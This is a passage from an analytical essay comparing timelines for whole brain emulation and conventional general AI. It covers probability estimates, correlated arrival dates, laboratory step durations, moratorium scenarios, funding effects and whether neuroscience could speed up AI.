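(1.9% × 0.55) + (18.1% × 0.075) + (20% × 0.04) + (20% × 0.02) + (20% × 0.005) ≈ 4%.

Almost a quarter of that 4% comes from splitting the ties before 2040. Splitting them favors emulation, because Sandberg's model has hardly any arrivals before 2030, while someone who shares Patel's view would put most of AI's probability around 2030. The calculation also uses Sandberg's early finishing line for emulation. Requiring an emulation to be cheaper than a worker would lower both results.

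### Why the two dates move together

The arrival dates of emulation and conventional AI are related. Cheaper chips bring both forward and, more importantly, capable AI would speed up emulation by tracing neurons, choosing experiments and writing the models. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say emulation might arrive sooner than current progress suggests, partly because AI could automate parts of the research or set off an economic boom. Both would require very good AI, so if a human emulation exists in 2038, AI will probably have already taken over a lot of office work.

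The table shows how much this could matter. If we list the possible dates for each route from earliest to latest and pair them in order, early emulation always goes with early AI. With the slower AI weights, emulation then comes first about 1% of the time, which is its half of the ties before 2040. Pairing the earliest emulation dates with the latest AI dates raises the figure to 25%. The 18% lies between these, and the individual percentages for each route are the same in all three cases.

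Something like the second pairing could happen if government bans on advanced AI drove its researchers and money to emulation. In most other futures, progress in AI helps emulation. If we accept the weights behind the 18% and 4% estimates, the true figures are therefore probably lower.

### From general AI to a working emulation

If general AI arrived tomorrow, Sandberg's median of 2064 would be much too late for emulation, but emulation would still come second. The author of *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates a delay of six months at the very least, and more likely over a year. AI could do the tracing and programming almost immediately. The remaining steps involve living cells and preserved tissue:

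| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---:|---|
| Finding the learning rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing on a mouse | 2–4 months | Scanning a brain, running the model and correcting mistakes |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue |

These steps mostly have to happen in order. Researchers need learning rules before they can test them in a mouse emulation, and a team that left an important molecular label out of the human scan would have to scan another brain.

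The shortest times in the table add up to seven months, so finishing in six requires some steps to overlap. The longest add up to 20 months. The six-month schedule assumes that molecular simulations replace most of the cell experiments, with one batch of neurons to derive the rules and another to check them, and that everything works the first time. It also needs roughly $10 billion of equipment. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 fast expansion microscopes, which don't exist yet. The chemical preparation would still take several weeks, regardless of the number of microscopes.

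Even the longer schedule leaves little time to test how well an emulation learns. At five times human speed, the memo's practical limit, checking how an emulation coped with a year of office work would take at least ten weeks. A careful team might also want to emulate a monkey before a human. So more than a year is a better guess than six months, and that would still be far faster than any forecast that assumes no general AI.

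### Stopping AI long enough

The clearest way for emulation to finish first is for conventional AI to stop advancing. Bradley and Saad imagine such a future to examine how people might mistreat digital minds, not to make a prediction. In their scenario, AI causes a series of disasters in the late 2030s, and governments ban any AI more advanced than the leading model of 2030. By 2080, scientists have emulated flies, mice and monkeys, and consider emulation the most promising path to general AI.

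Yet even in this story, emulation might not be the first to do most paid work. Developers can keep improving AI of the permitted size, and that AI becomes essential to the economy. It can't do the best science or write the best novels, but it might well do the tasks behind half of desk-work wages. For emulation to come first, a ban would have to start before AI could do that much, and prevent cheaper or better-organised versions of existing models from doing it later. The ban would also have to exempt emulations, but a rule about what machines can do might also cover them.

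The ban would also have to last a long time. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 32% chance of surviving the 22 years to Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s, and about a 12% chance of surviving 42 years. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates a roughly 10% chance that world politics would permit a moratorium at all, assuming emulations would be useful enough to wait for. A moratorium that began after general AI existed would need to last only a year or so for an emulation to appear, but by then AI would already have passed the finishing line.

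### Spending as much on brains as on AI

A very large budget would bring emulation forward, but slowly at first. The memo's author expects extra money to have essentially no useful effect if general AI is less than five years away, because the field is tiny and would have to train people and build laboratories. If general AI is 20 years away, the author guesses that the field will have spent about $3 billion by then, and that everything it learns will shorten the remaining work by only three months. That guess assumes modest funding, whereas hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for many approaches at once, including some that look hopeless today.

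For example, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of a crash programme for emulation, cites an estimate by Logan Collins that X-rays from a particle accelerator could scan a whole human brain in about a year. At the speeds researchers have demonstrated on tiny samples, the scan would take millions of years, according to the 2026 memo. A well-funded programme could test how much of that gap better machines would close. But even after a one-year scan, the team would still lack the brain's learning rules, and AI companies would presumably keep spending while the programme ran. Extra money for emulation is most likely to put it ahead of AI if investors also lose faith in AI.

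### If the brain turns out to be simple

If the brain is simpler than expected, researchers could use cruder digital neurons, stain the tissue for fewer molecules and run the emulation on a smaller computer. The fruit fly model gives some reason to hope for such simplicity, because it predicted feeding even though its neurons were all identical. In Sandberg's model, the most extreme results come from runs where the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough arrives late. By then computers are so cheap that $1 million could run billions of emulations, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these cases.

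If a few simple rules turned out to explain how brains learn, that would affect the cost of emulation more than which route finishes first. Emulation would still require scanning a brain and tracing its wiring, and AI developers could use the same rules without scanning anyone.

### Brain research could help AI first

Byrnes argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that a team working towards emulation would come to understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build a brain-like AI, and that somebody would then build one before the emulation was ready. Such a system would still count as conventional AI.

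So far, AI has borrowed little from neuroscience. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring general AI forward by about a day. The memo lists 20 important advances in neural networks and credits neuroscience with a strong influence on only two, the original idea of a neural network and a type of network used for images. But this record is weak evidence about how much AI could borrow from an emulation project close to success, because neuroscientists have never had a reliable account of how the brain learns.

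Emulation has its best chance if conventional AI stalls for decades because it lacks some important idea, and Byrnes's argument also matters most in that case. The stall would give emulation more time, but the work on emulation could supply the missing idea. If conventional AI instead keeps improving as it has, it won't need help from brain research.

It then matters which part of the research finishes last. In the 64% of Sandberg's runs where hardware or scanning finishes last, AI developers could use the completed neuroscience while the emulation team waited for bigger computers or better microscopes. In the 35% where neuroscience finishes last, the scanners and computers are already available, so an emulation could follow the discovery sooner. The emulation team would still have to test its model on animals, while AI developers could try the new learning rules on a computer the same day.
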